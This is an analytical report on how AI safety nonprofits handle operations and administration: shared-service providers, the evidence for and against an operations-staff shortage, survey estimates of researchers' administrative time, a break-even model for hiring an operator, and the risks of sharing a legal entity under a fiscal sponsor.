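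University groups that rely on BERI's free services have reason to watch its finances. In 2024 BERI spent $1.8 million more than it received and ended the year with net assets of $4.3 million. Donors had restricted all but $0.9 million of that to particular purposes. The shortfall may shrink now that MATS has its own legal entity. The tax return is more useful for a recent account than BERI's own annual reports, because in July 2025 its *Transparency* page listed reports only up to 2023.

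BERI's January 2022 survey is the best evidence on what shared services do for researchers. BERI wrote to 58 people from its 14 collaborations, and 28 replied anonymously. They estimated that without BERI's help, 35 per cent of the projects it had supported would not have happened, and another 54 per cent would have happened more slowly or taken more of the researchers' own time and effort. They estimated that BERI had made 1 per cent of projects slower or more difficult, which is the average of one answer of 20 per cent and 22 answers of zero.

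These effects are large, but there are reasons to discount them. People who receive a free service have little reason to criticise it, and BERI chose to survey mostly people it had helped recently. The averages also treat every respondent as having had the same number of projects, as BERI acknowledges. The 30 people who didn't reply may have found BERI less useful. If all 30 thought that all their projects would have happened anyway, the 35 per cent would fall to about 17 per cent.

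The survey also counted projects, so a workshop and a two-year research programme each count as one, and respondents did not estimate how much time they had saved. A better survey would ask researchers to record their administrative hours for a few months before and after BERI started helping.

In written comments, respondents liked having a contact who answered quickly and found a way round problems that their university made "incredibly painful or impossible". One thought that BERI's advice was good about 90 per cent of the time, but that they would sometimes have done better to follow their own intuition. Another lost access to BERI after leaving an organisation and had to move operations elsewhere.

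### Operations agencies

An operations agency suits an organisation that doesn't have enough finance or recruitment work to fill a full-time job. Impact Ops, one such agency, opened in April 2023. Its three founders had worked on operations at Effective Ventures, a legal home for effective altruism projects. Its first clients included METR, which measures what AI models can do.

Impact Ops had 11 staff and more than 50 active clients by 2025, according to its *Lessons learned from two years supporting high impact*. Its clients typically have about ten staff and a budget of about $1 million, though they range from one person to 64. Many work on catastrophic risks such as those from AI, but most do not, so Impact Ops's figures also cover other causes.

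| Service | Work in the first two years |
|---|---|
| Finance, from budgets to bookkeeping | More than 25 organisations |
| Recruitment | More than 80 hiring rounds |
| Setting up legal entities | More than 15 projects |
| Checks on donors, grantees and partners | More than 80 subjects |
| Audits of a client's operations | 4 |
| Databases and other systems | 22 |

Clients most often ask for finance, recruitment and help with setting up an entity. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, used Impact Ops when it left its fiscal sponsor. Impact Ops designed the accounts for Giving What We Can's new British and American entities, obtained a British licence to sponsor visas and arranged for it to employ people abroad. Leaving a sponsor creates a lot of this work at once, but a permanent employee who specialised in it would have little to do afterwards.

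The founders originally planned to offer human resources work and administration of Salesforce, a customer database system, but dropped both in 2024 when they saw what clients wanted. They also found it hard to combine free help for other nonprofits with a business that depends on fees.

Impact Ops had more success with hiring generalists first, to develop the services and win clients, and specialists later. It also found that teams mixing people from the nonprofit sector with people from other professions got better results, especially in recruitment, where they could reach candidates outside the usual circles. This gives some support to hiring experienced outsiders, although the evidence comes from an agency that sells recruitment services.

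Impact Ops says it hasn't paid much attention to measuring how much its work changes what its clients achieve. It relies on the market instead, reasoning that satisfied clients will come back and recommend it. It earned more than $1 million in fees over two years and expected to repay its start-up loan in 2025.

Paying clients are better evidence than testimonials, because they could have spent the money on something else. With at least 50 clients, the fees average very roughly $20,000 per client over the two years, far less than an employee would cost. But clients can tell whether their accounts are accurate more easily than whether another supplier would have done them as well for less. Clients who are happy with their accounts also haven't necessarily produced more research.

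### Four specialists or one generalist

An employee of Rethink Priorities' Special Projects team, writing in a personal capacity, made the case for buying expertise by the hour. In the employee's example, an organisation needs 2,000 hours of operations work a year, about one full-time job, split equally among compliance, finance, human resources and recruitment. It can hire one generalist or pay four specialists for 500 hours each.

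The employee thinks the specialists would usually do better. Few people are good at all four jobs, and those who are tend to be expensive. Specialists also work faster in their own areas, so the four might bill 5 to 15 per cent fewer hours, or 1,700 to 1,900 in total. The employee calls this estimate highly variable and speculative.

The argument depends on prices, which the example leaves out. Suppose a generalist earns $100,000 and costs $120,000 with taxes and benefits. Specialists at $90 an hour would cost $153,000 to $171,000, so the generalist is cheaper. The specialists would have to charge no more than about $63 to $71 an hour to match the generalist's cost. But if a generalist with all four skills costs $190,000, the specialists are cheaper at $90 an hour. The organisation therefore has to decide how good its generalist needs to be before it can compare the two options.

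Managing four specialists also takes more of the director's time than managing one employee. At an hour a week each for 50 weeks, the director would spend 200 hours a year instead of 50. Because they work faster, the specialists save 100 to 300 hours of operations work, but they take up 150 more hours of the director's time, which may be harder to replace.

The employee acknowledges that coordination gets harder as more people are involved, and suggests buying several services from one provider whose staff share information with each other. Rethink's team sells this kind of package. The suggestion may still be right, but the employee does not report any client's costs before and after switching to a single provider.

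Buying by the hour makes more sense for a smaller team. A group of four with 400 hours of administration a year could buy 100 hours from each kind of specialist for $36,000, still at $90 an hour, and would probably get better advice on employment law than a generalist could give. Bookkeeping is easy to buy this way even from firms outside AI safety. Jitasa, an American firm with just over 300 staff, keeps the books of more than 1,500 small nonprofits.

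Part-time specialists are less useful to a group that wants to double in size. They can run its payroll and advertise its jobs, but the director would still have to make the decisions that employers want experienced operators to handle.

### Shared offices

Some organisations share office space as well as administration. Constellation's office brings together people from many safety organisations, and the London Initiative for Safe AI is a similar centre in London. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) tried offering co-working space in its new London office in 2025. A team that rents desks in one of these offices doesn't have to negotiate a lease, buy furniture or run a building, and it can ask neighbouring teams which accountant they use.

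The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research in AI and other sciences, offers office space, grants and computing through its "nodes" in San Francisco and Berlin. Grants under its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call, open until 31 October 2026, typically range from $30,000 to $100,000. Applicants can ask for any of the three kinds of support, but Foresight strongly prefers people who will work at a node and projects that use AI as their main tool. Applicants can also let Foresight pass their application to Lightcone Commons, which could save them from writing a second one. Foresight doesn't offer to employ the team or keep its accounts, so a team without its own legal entity might still need a fiscal sponsor.

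Managers of these offices argue that researchers learn from the people around them, but no one seems to have compared the work of similar teams inside and outside a shared office. The comparison would be difficult because the offices select their members and may attract stronger teams. The price of a desk can also be less than it costs to provide. Mox, a San Francisco space with 40,000 square feet and room for more than 300 desks, deliberately runs at a loss and asks donors to cover the difference.

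## The case that operations is not the main constraint

A payroll service, a fiscal sponsor or a new head of operations will lead to more research only if nothing else limits the research first. Several people in the field think something else usually does, most often a shortage of senior researchers. Nobody seems to have set out the whole sceptical case in one place. The evidence for it comes from interviews with employers, a small survey, job advertisements and one founder's experience, most of it collected for other purposes.

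### Too few people to supervise juniors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research, which runs a training programme. They said the field has many talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality suffers, so an organisation can have money and good candidates and still be unable to grow. Many organisations therefore hire only people who need very little supervision.

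More than ten hiring managers told BlueDot Impact that they mainly wanted people who could lead work independently, according to *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. BlueDot's examples of such people are in engineering, research, communications and policy, with none in operations. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that research managers, who guide other people's projects, are particularly hard to find.

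A lack of supervisors could cancel out the benefit of a head of operations. Take the hypothetical group of twelve whose director had time to add only one researcher, although a grant covered six salaries. Suppose it consists of the director, three senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, and eight juniors, which leaves room to supervise one more. Hiring a head of operations would give the group enough administrative time for five more researchers, but it could still supervise only one more junior.

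Hiring another senior researcher instead doesn't help much either. That hire uses 105 of the director's 200 spare hours, and the remaining 95 aren't enough to take on anyone else. But if the group hires both, it can spend the other four salaries on juniors and supervise them all. In this case neither post is the bottleneck by itself, and an employer who has filled one will naturally complain about lacking the other.

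There are also reasons to doubt that supervisors are scarcer than operators. MATS trains researchers, so it has an interest in what research employers want, and Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions. In the 2025 survey by 80,000 Hours, great chiefs of staff headed the list of hires that leaders found hardest to make, followed by people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Senior researchers were not on the list. GovAI's job advertisement *Talent Program Manager* lists research supervisors, research managers and operations leads together among the experienced people the field needs most.

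Ryan Kidd of MATS, who helped edit Teichman's report, doesn't draw the sceptical conclusion. He told the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest gains in building the field would come from "amplifiers", his word for people who manage and communicate. Teichman also found growing demand for amplifiers.

Part of the disagreement is about how to classify research managers. The two job-seekers who interviewed employers in 2026 counted them as generalists, while sceptics count them as part of the research shortage, so both sides can cite the same vacancy as evidence. Zurek notes that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, which suggests that some capable operators could do the job if they learned enough about the research.

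Employers could settle much of this by keeping records. Whenever an organisation turned down a researcher it wanted and could afford to hire, it would note whether it lacked a supervisor, administrative capacity or both. A year of such records from twenty organisations would be more useful than another round of interviews about what is hard to find.

### A shortage that a referral can end

One participant in the 2026 interviews, from a small, established research organisation, said that hiring operators was not one of the organisation's main problems. Its most recent difficulty in hiring one ended when someone recommended a suitable person.

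A founder of Apollo Research also wrote, soon after the organisation started in 2023, that operations had seemed likely to be a bottleneck but no longer did, because many good operators wanted to enter the field and new groups could get outside help, as Apollo did from Rethink Priorities. The founder thought older organisations had struggled largely because they made the job unattractive, sometimes describing it as all the work nobody else wanted to do.

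The two job-seekers suggest four ways to read what employers told them:

- The whole field has a continuous shortage.
- Employers, candidates and funders have three separate problems that look like one from outside. Employers can't find people who meet their standards, candidates can't get in, and funders can't find organisations able to grow.
- Individual organisations run short when somebody leaves, then solve the problem through a referral or a promotion.
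- The shortage affects particular posts at particular stages, such as senior operators at young organisations.

They think their interviews fit the first three readings and give limited support to the fourth. But an earlier MATS report, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), gives the fourth more support. It drew on 31 interviews and found that technical organisations with fewer than ten full-time-equivalent staff mostly wanted people to run experiments. Those with 10 to 30 also prioritised managers and communicators. This would explain why a new group such as Apollo could manage with paid outside help while a larger one can't grow without a head of operations.

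Participants disagreed about whether the problem will correct itself. Some expected a larger and better-known field to attract experienced people without special effort. Others thought that organisations which hire through their own contacts will keep finding the same kind of person, however large the field becomes. The easing around 2020 supports the first view, although the field was much smaller then.

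A referral can move a shortage without reducing it, which weakens the optimistic view. If one safety organisation recruits its head of operations from another, the first will report that its problem is solved and the second will start searching. One participant who matches candidates with employers said about half of the roles they match in a year are in or close to operations. That shows steady demand across many employers, but also that many of these posts get filled.

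Telling these possibilities apart would require tracking vacancies over several years, recording how long each one lasted and where the new hire came from. If growth is solving the problem, posts should fill faster each year and more hires should come from outside the field. If the problem is local, long vacancies should cluster in a few organisations or follow departures. If the shortage is continuous, most organisations should have long vacancies, and each hire from inside the field should open another post.

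### Who reports the shortage

Most of the people who describe a shortage of operations staff train them, sell operational help or want such jobs themselves. The job-seekers list that interest among the biases in their own work. They may all be right, but people who hired without trouble rarely write about it.

The sources also overlap, so there is less independent evidence than there appears to be. BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, an event page, calls generalists the field's biggest talent bottleneck, but it takes this claim from two recent analyses, one of them apparently Kairos and Constellation's, and adds no new evidence. BlueDot's own interviews with hiring managers had not singled out operators. Zurek warns that her review relies heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, particularly MATS, and both job-seekers commented on her draft. However, the job-seekers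 did not see Kairos and Constellation's post until they were finishing their own, so at least two groups reached similar conclusions separately.

Kairos and Constellation's choice of vacancies also favours their conclusion. According to a note in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), they mostly left out non-research posts that outsiders could fill, so an organisation quickly hiring an accountant would hardly affect their figures. The figures may be right for programme managers and still be weak evidence about operations as a whole.

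Job advertisements are less prone to this kind of bias. *What 3 654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. Employers wanted research skills in 43 per cent of them, operations skills in 15 to 19 per cent, and legal and finance skills in 1.2 per cent each. The range for operations is wide because the board's operations label used to include strategy.

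Those figures support the sceptics, but the pattern is very different among the 349 leadership posts. About 36 per cent called for operations skills and 9 per cent for research skills, though the old label probably inflates the operations figure here too. This supports the narrower claim that the field needs senior people who can run organisations. Still, an advertisement doesn't show whether the employer had trouble finding the skills it wanted. The board also omits posts that employers fill privately, which may include many senior operations jobs.

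### Hundreds of applicants and an empty post

Sceptics can also argue that employers are creating the shortage by being too selective. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026), the two job-seekers' follow-up, draws on 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and people who work on recruitment. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects post. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed ready to advance, far more than the zero to five that Kairos and Constellation describe. But interviewees reported that some posts stayed empty for months.

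Some hiring processes seem badly out of proportion to the job. A senior professional who applied to manage a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including eight hours of work tests, several interviews and a work trial. Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that really tested whether candidates had attended the right events or knew the right vocabulary. Several people in AI safety had told a commenter with more than twenty years in public health that former government employees are too rigid, although public health workers often have to make decisions with too little information.

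Some employers say they would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. Whether that makes sense depends on how much damage a bad hire does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer planning for the next two years has a candidate with a 70 per cent chance of working out. It could instead search for eight more months and find someone with a 90 per cent chance. Either way, if the hire failed, the employer would need six months to recognise it and eight more to find a replacement, who would do well.

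If the employer hires now, it can expect about 20 months of good work, compared with about 15 if it waits. Hiring now makes a bad hire 20 percentage points more likely, so waiting is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad hire outweighs about 26 months of good work. An operator who misses tax deadlines and drives away colleagues might do that much harm in a small organisation, but most disappointing hires probably don't.

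Employers can reply that candidates who look qualified often aren't. One organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs were "surprisingly underperformant" in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well. Of the 20 promising candidates in a round, only two or three might do well in a trial. That would be close to Kairos and Constellation's figure, although the two figures describe different stages of hiring.

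Poor hiring is itself an operations problem. A commenter on the follow-up, who had worked in regulated finance, thought that safety organisations often leave recruitment to staff with no expertise in it, who then become afraid of making mistakes and favour people they already know. If that is right, the operational skill the field lacks is recruitment, and a few good recruiters shared among many organisations might achieve more than training hundreds of new generalists.

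Organisations could test whether suitable people are scarce by sharing their runners-up. With the candidates' permission, an employer would pass on the details of two or three people who did well in its work trial but didn't get the job. If other employers hired them quickly and were happy with them a year later, suitable people were available. If those employers also turned them down after their own trials, the shortage would more likely be real.

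### If AI takes over the paperwork

Any shortage of operations staff may not last if AI systems take over much of the work. Many administrative tasks consist of sorting records, filling in forms and drafting standard documents, which language models might do cheaply. An organisation could spend a year training an operations hire and then no longer need one.

A fairly modest improvement in AI tools could make a large difference. Suppose the tools halved the time every administrative task takes in the group of twelve. The director would spend 150 hours a year on the current staff instead of 300, leaving 350 spare hours. Each new researcher would take 52.5 hours, so the director could add all six without a head of operations, if the group could supervise them. If the tools halved only the time spent on routine work, and recruiting and settling in each person took 100 hours instead of 80, the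 director could add three.

That second possibility is worth taking seriously, because AI has already made recruitment harder. Recruiters told the two job-seekers about CVs that matched the advertised post too closely to be genuine, and one recruiter had spoken to applicants who could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs. Zurek heard that language models don't screen applications very well, and that staff of training programmes are usually sceptical of using them except to reject obvious mismatches.

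Safety organisations seem to have published much less about using AI for accounts or grant applications. A model can prepare a payroll file or a draft budget, but someone still has to notice errors, approve payments and answer to the tax authority. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers get more out of AI tools than juniors, because they recognise and correct bad code that juniors often accept. If the same is true of finance, AI would reduce the need for junior administrators and make experienced ones, who are already harder to find, more valuable.

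Kairos and Constellation think it plausible that, once AI progress speeds up sharply, safety research will be automated sooner than most other work. Teichman's interviewees expect less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, and more for people with judgement who can direct AI systems and work well with others. If AI did take over research first, operators would become scarcer relative to researchers. But an organisation that needed fewer researchers would also have fewer people to recruit, pay and get visas for, so it might need fewer operators too.

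Organisations could find out which is happening by recording administrative hours per employee before and after they adopt AI tools, including the time spent checking and correcting the results. The sceptics predict that those hours will fall substantially without a rise in errors. If AI is replacing administrators faster than researchers, advertisements for junior operations posts should also become rarer compared with those for junior research posts. Zurek, who compiled the advertisement data, has said she would like to repeat the analysis in 2027.

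## How much research time administration takes

Nobody seems to have measured how much time AI safety researchers spend on administration. No organisation appears to have published time logs, and no funder seems to have surveyed its grantees about their hours. Even Kairos and Constellation, which argue most strongly that the field lacks operators, rely on their own experience of hiring and on conversations with leaders.

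The best figures come from surveys of American academics with federal grants, who said that more than 40 per cent of their time on that research went to other tasks. That figure needs a lot of adjustment before we can apply it to a three-person safety group.

### What AI safety organisations have reported

The founder of Formation Research estimates that administration takes about 5 per cent of working time, which is the closest figure to a direct measurement. This is one person's impression, from a group that has outside help and does not yet have a full team. Jaime Sevilla reported "hundreds of hours" saved at Epoch but did not state over what period, and BERI's survey counted projects instead of hours.

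Staff ratios might give an indirect measure, because an organisation that pays one operator for every six researchers must think the work is worth that much. But existing counts of the field do not count operators separately. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the volunteer's count of about 1,100 workers, lists each organisation's category and number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), but not how many of those FTEs do research. Another count, of AI governance staff in the United States, used individual job titles but divided operations staff between the research and advocacy totals.

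Kairos and Constellation's rough estimates imply about one non-researcher for every ten researchers, but many of those non-researchers run courses or fellowships and do no administration for a research team. Rethink Priorities' Special Projects programme had about 0.7 FTE staff per sponsored project in 2023, but that figure is hard to interpret without the number of people who worked on each project.

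The right ratio also depends on how fast an organisation is growing. In *Interactive model*, a forum post about hiring, an 80,000 Hours staff member describes misjudging how many people the organisation would need. The writer estimated from a list of projects and the time each would take, which left out unforeseen projects, coordination, staff who left or went on leave, and how much harder it is to run a retreat for 60 people than for ten. The writer also still partly thought of 80,000 Hours as an organisation of ten. An organisation's current ratio may therefore reflect how many operators it thought it needed a year ago.

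### Three surveys of American academics

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a programme run by US federal agencies and research institutions to reduce paperwork, has surveyed academics about their workload three times. *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey* (Rockwell, 2009) reports that in 2005 the partnership invited 23,325 people who led or jointly led federally funded projects, and 6,081 (26 per cent) replied. On average, respondents spent 42.3 per cent of their research time for federal projects on meeting requirements.

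The second survey ran from January to March 2012 and produced the same average. For the *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014), the Partnership invited 53,428 lead researchers at 111 institutions and analysed 13,453 responses, again a response rate of about 26 per cent. It asked them to divide their time on federally funded research among five activities:

| Activity | Average share of time |
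|---|---|
| Active research, including reading, experiments, analysis and writing up results | 57.7% |
| Preparing proposals and their budgets | 15.4% |
| Administration before the award, such as approvals and protocols | 5.7% |
| Administration after the award, such as purchasing, budgets and managing staff | 13.6% |
| Progress and final reports | 7.6% |

The third survey, in 2018, found 44.3 per cent, or about 12 hours a week, according to *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025). The slides describe the increase as statistically significant but do not give the sample or the response rate.

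In 2012, at least 80 per cent of respondents dealt with project finances, personnel and effort reporting (certifying how much time staff spent on each grant). About two thirds of those who dealt with finances or personnel said the work took substantial time from their research. Fewer respondents had the most time-consuming tasks. Almost 80 per cent of those who had to follow animal research rules said these took substantial time, as did about 70 per cent of those who needed approval for research on human subjects.

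Most AI safety groups keep no laboratory animals, so the overall average is probably the wrong comparison for them. Schneider and colleagues also grouped respondents by the kinds of requirements they faced. Respondents with only the common duties of finances, personnel and effort reporting lost 40 per cent of their research time on average, while those with two or more specialised sets of requirements lost about 46 per cent. The small difference suggests that ordinary administration and proposals account for most of the lost time.

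The 42 per cent is a share of the time spent on federal research projects, though people often misread it as a share of the working week. Respondents in 2012 spent about half their working time on research, and nearly three quarters of that on federal projects. Multiplying these averages gives about 15 per cent of the working week. The figure falls to about 7 per cent without proposals and reports, which Schneider and colleagues accept may contribute to the research itself.

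It isn't clear which of these figures applies to a nonprofit. Researchers there don't teach, so nearly the whole week may be research time. If administration grows in proportion to research time, 42 per cent is the better starting point, but if it depends on the number of grants, a nonprofit researcher with one grant might be closer to 15 per cent.

Newer work hasn't replaced these surveys. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) repeats the figure of more than 40 per cent but takes it from the Partnership, so it isn't independent confirmation. For *Administrative burden in Australian universities* (2026), Woelert, Chesters and colleagues asked academics across the country which administrative burdens they face and what causes them. Only 45 per cent of the more than 3,200 researchers surveyed by the publisher Elsevier in 113 countries thought they had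 enough time for research, according to Research Information's *Only 45 per cent of researchers have sufficient time for research*. But teaching and clinical work, as well as administration, can leave researchers short of time.

### Reasons to think the academics overestimated

Respondents to the 2012 survey were recalling an academic year that had ended months earlier, and nobody checked their answers against a diary. People with a heavy workload may also have been more likely to answer a survey about workload. If the 74 per cent who didn't take part lost 30 per cent of their research time, the average for everyone invited would be about 33 per cent instead of 42.

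The list of activities may also have raised the total. Four of the five options counted as time away from active research, and one of those included managing project staff. A professor who spends an hour helping a student plan the week might reasonably have counted it as either active research or staff management.

Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Respondents thought enough administrative help would save them about 27 per cent of their administrative time. Schneider and colleagues put that saving at roughly four hours a week in one place and just over five in another. If four hours is 27 per cent, respondents spend about 15 hours a week on administration for federal projects, and about 35 hours on those projects in total. But they also said federal research took up only about 36 per cent of their working time, which would mean a working week of nearly 100 hours. Averages and medians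 don't multiply exactly, but such a large gap suggests people were guessing at some of these numbers.

Most respondents in 2012 also agreed that the administrative workload had grown over the previous five or six years, yet the average share they reported was the same as in 2005. Both could be true if their research hours had grown as well. Otherwise, they misjudged either the trend or the share.

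The Partnership's members have doubted the figure. In *Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP)*, Leonard (2020) presented the third survey's results for his university, where 92 researchers reported an average of 44.6 per cent. He then asked his colleagues whether 45 per cent was representative and whether it felt right.

### How a small nonprofit differs from a university

Only lead researchers took part in these surveys. They write the proposals and manage the budgets, so the students and postdoctoral researchers in their groups presumably lose less time. If a professor loses 42 per cent and four junior colleagues lose 5 per cent each, the average for the group is about 12 per cent. Applying the professor's figure to every member of a safety team will greatly exaggerate the loss.

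Federal grants also come with rules that private funders don't usually impose, such as effort reporting. Safety funders ask for much shorter proposals than medical research agencies do (see the earlier comparison of application forms). Both differences should lighten the administrative burden on a safety nonprofit.

On the other hand, a university employs people to run payroll, check contracts and file tax returns. The academics in the survey lost their 42 per cent even with that help, while an independent nonprofit has to do those jobs itself. The National Academies note that smaller institutions may lack the staff or expertise to meet federal requirements, which sometimes keeps them out of research they could do well. A safety group of four has even less capacity, though it faces fewer of those requirements.

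Some of these differences would raise the share and others would lower it, and nobody has measured any of them in AI safety. Administration might plausibly take 5 to 30 per cent of a small team's research time, but this is a guess based on one founder's estimate and on surveys of a different kind of worker.

### When an operator pays for itself

Whether hiring an operator makes sense depends on the size of the team. Suppose, for illustration, that eight researchers each lose 15 per cent of their time to administration, a total of 1.2 FTE. An operator who takes over two thirds of that work would return 0.8 FTE to research.

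If operators and researchers cost the same, the group could instead spend the operator's salary on a ninth researcher. That researcher would also lose 15 per cent of their time to administration, so the hire would add 0.85 FTE of research, slightly more than the 0.8 FTE gained from the operator. For a group that already has nine researchers, the operator is a little better.

More generally, suppose a team has *n* researchers who each lose a share *a* of their time, and an operator would remove a share *r* of that loss. If the operator costs *c* times as much as a researcher, hiring the operator adds more research when

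*n* × *a* × *r* > *c* × (1 − *a*).

If an operator costs a fifth less than a researcher (*c* = 0.8), the operator is the better hire once there are seven or more researchers.

A team of three loses 0.45 FTE to administration and would get back 0.3 by hiring an operator. That is a poor return on a full-time salary, but a part-time operator could be worthwhile. If an operator takes as long on each task as the researchers did, the team needs one for a day and a half a week. That costs 0.3 of a salary and frees 0.3 FTE for research, while the same money spent on a part-time researcher would add about 0.26 FTE. Three such teams could also share one full-time operator, who would free 0.9 FTE in total.

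The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. The last column gives the smallest team for which hiring a full-time operator adds at least as much research as hiring another researcher at the same pay.

| Assumptions | FTE returned, eight researchers | FTE returned, three researchers | Smallest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% lost, two thirds removed | 0.80 | 0.30 | 9 |
| 5% lost, two thirds removed | 0.27 | 0.10 | 29 |
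| 30% lost, two thirds removed | 1.60 | 0.60 | 4 |
| 15% lost, 27% removed | 0.32 | 0.12 | 21 |
| 15% lost, two thirds removed, 66% of the freed time spent on research | 0.53 | 0.20 | 13 |

The academics in 2012 thought adequate help would save them 27 per cent of their administrative time. About a quarter of them expected to save no more than a tenth, while a fifth expected to save more than half. A saving of two thirds is therefore optimistic by their standards. It is more plausible for a nonprofit with no administrative staff, because it still has the easy tasks to hand over. But much of the work of applying for grants is scientific argument, which an operator can't take over.

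The 66 per cent comes from an earlier survey the Partnership carried out in the 1990s, after federal agencies had relaxed some of their rules. More than 2,500 academics replied that the changes had saved them significant time. Schneider and colleagues report that these academics put 90 per cent of the saved time into scholarly activity, and 73 per cent of that portion directly into research, which multiplies to about 66 per cent. Researchers at a nonprofit have no students to teach, so they might put more of the saved time into research, but some of it would probably go on meetings and email.

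Most established safety groups without an operator are making a mistake if operators are the better hire from four researchers upwards, but hardly any are if the threshold is 29. Whether the field needs more operators therefore depends heavily on numbers nobody has collected.

### Costs and benefits the sum leaves out

Short administrative tasks can take up more research time than a timesheet would show. Suppose a researcher answers five payroll queries in a week, each taking ten minutes, and needs another 20 minutes after each one to get back into a difficult piece of work. The timesheet would show 50 minutes, but the researcher would lose two and a half hours. Self-reports could miss this recovery time, which partly offsets the reasons for thinking they are too high.

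A researcher who misclassifies an employee or misses a reporting deadline may also spend weeks correcting the mistake and delay a funder's next payment. If an error that takes 200 hours to fix has a one in ten chance of happening each year, the expected loss is 20 hours a year. That average understates how much such an error would hurt a team of three just before a paper deadline.

The calculation also treats every researcher's hour as equally valuable. The founder of a small team often does most of the administration. If the founder of a three-person team loses 35 per cent of their time to it and the others lose 5 per cent each, the total is still 0.45 FTE. But the founder may be the only person who can supervise juniors or decide which experiments to run, so an hour of the founder's time could be worth two of anyone else's.

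An operator also takes up some of the team's time, because somebody has to recruit them, explain the work and check it, at least at first. An hour a week of the founder's time is about 50 hours a year, or 0.03 FTE. For a team of three, that is a tenth of the 0.3 FTE the operator was supposed to free up.

Bad management can waste much more of the benefit. About a dozen operations staff at effective altruism organisations met to discuss problems in their jobs, and *Some problems in operations at EA orgs* lists four main themes: poor knowledge management, unrealistic expectations, bad delegation and a lack of respect for operations. If researchers don't explain what they need, an operator has to keep asking, and the researchers lose some of the time they had hoped to save.

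Universities have also struggled with research administration. Many employ administrators to help researchers manage grants, but these administrators report heavy workloads and stress, and poor relations between them and the researchers create extra work for both sides. These findings come from a 2020 paper by Corona Villalobos on American medical research, as summarised in *The post-award effort of managing and reporting on funded research*, a review of earlier studies.

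The calculation also leaves out that an operator may let a group with unspent money hire more researchers, as in the earlier example of the group of twelve. The extra researchers could easily matter more than the 0.8 FTE. An established group of eight that doesn't want to grow would gain only the time.

### A study that could measure the loss

Fiscal sponsors could measure the lost time fairly cheaply when existing teams join them. Suppose several sponsors find 20 teams, averaging four people each, that handle their own administration and want to move under a sponsor. The sponsors draw lots to decide which ten teams join immediately and which ten join six months later.

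The teams that wait serve as a comparison group. Teams are most likely to look for a sponsor after a few months of unusually bad paperwork, and the next few months would probably have been easier anyway. Without the comparison group, the sponsor would appear to have caused that improvement.

Before anyone joins, each researcher would get a phone prompt at five random moments every working day for four weeks. They would pick what they are doing from a short list: research, fundraising, reports, accounts and payroll, hiring, legal work, dealing with the sponsor, or something else. At 20 seconds per answer, the 100 prompts would take each person a little over half an hour. Random prompts would catch short tasks that people forget, and researchers wouldn't have to estimate a whole year from memory.

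Both groups repeat the exercise in the fifth month, before the second group joins. Because they do it at the same time of year, tax deadlines and grant rounds should affect them about equally. The first group does it again after a year, when its members have learned the sponsor's procedures.

The main result would be how much more the share of time spent on research rose in the teams that joined than in the teams still waiting. Measuring only time spent on accounts and payroll could overstate the benefit, since researchers might now spend that time on expense forms and requests for approval. The sponsors would also record the hours their own staff spent on each team, along with late payments and missed deadlines. If researchers saved 300 hours and the sponsor's staff spent 400 doing the same work, the arrangement might still be worthwhile, even though the work would take 100 more hours in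 total.

With only ten teams in each group, the study could probably detect a fall in administration from 15 per cent of working time to 5, but it might well miss a fall to 12. Finding even 20 suitable teams would be difficult, because the sponsors in this field are small and many projects join one when they start, so they have no earlier period to compare. Sponsors could widen the sample by including small research teams from outside AI safety. They could also follow teams that leave to become independent, whose administrative time should rise if sponsorship had been saving them work.

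## Whether a shared legal entity saves more than it costs

A sponsor can save its projects hundreds of hours of paperwork, but those projects all share its lawsuits, scandals and bank account. The best-documented example is Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed many of effective altruism's best-known projects, including several that work on AI. A regulator investigated it, auditors checked its accounts, and the chief executive of its American half wrote at length about its mistakes. The evidence is better than for most questions about operations, but it comes from one sponsor in an unusual crisis. Evidence on sponsors that run out of money comes mostly from news reports about charities in other fields.

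### The objection to sharing

Elizabeth (2023) argued in *EA orgs' legal structure inhibits risk taking and information sharing* that projects in one entity share legal claims, and that a scandal at one also hurts the others because the public tends to doubt that they are independent. The sponsor therefore has good reason to stop a project from taking a risk that it would take on its own. Even when nobody would object, the project has to ask, and busy people end up negotiating over something most of them don't care about.

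She thinks sponsorship suits work that is small, temporary or experimental, and a sponsor had housed a short project of her own. She guesses that it stops being worthwhile when several large organisations share one entity. She suggests that people may miss this because the benefits are predictable, while the drawbacks are irregular and hard to see.

Her main examples concern Effective Ventures, mostly after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's foundation had been a major donor to effective altruism, and a court later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The examples differ in how directly she knew about them:

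- The leader of one project wanted to comment publicly on a controversial issue, and someone at Effective Ventures said no. Elizabeth heard this from the leader, whom she doesn't name. On reading her draft, the leader added that the comments had been angry, and that Effective Ventures might have agreed if pressed.
- William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism and then a trustee of the British charity, had written reflections on Bankman-Fried, but Effective Ventures told him not to publish them. This was second-hand, from Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong.
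- The board stopped Giving What We Can's annual pledge drive. Elizabeth was relaying a statement by Luke Freeman, its executive director, who said the board had made a cautious rule and had no time to consider exceptions.

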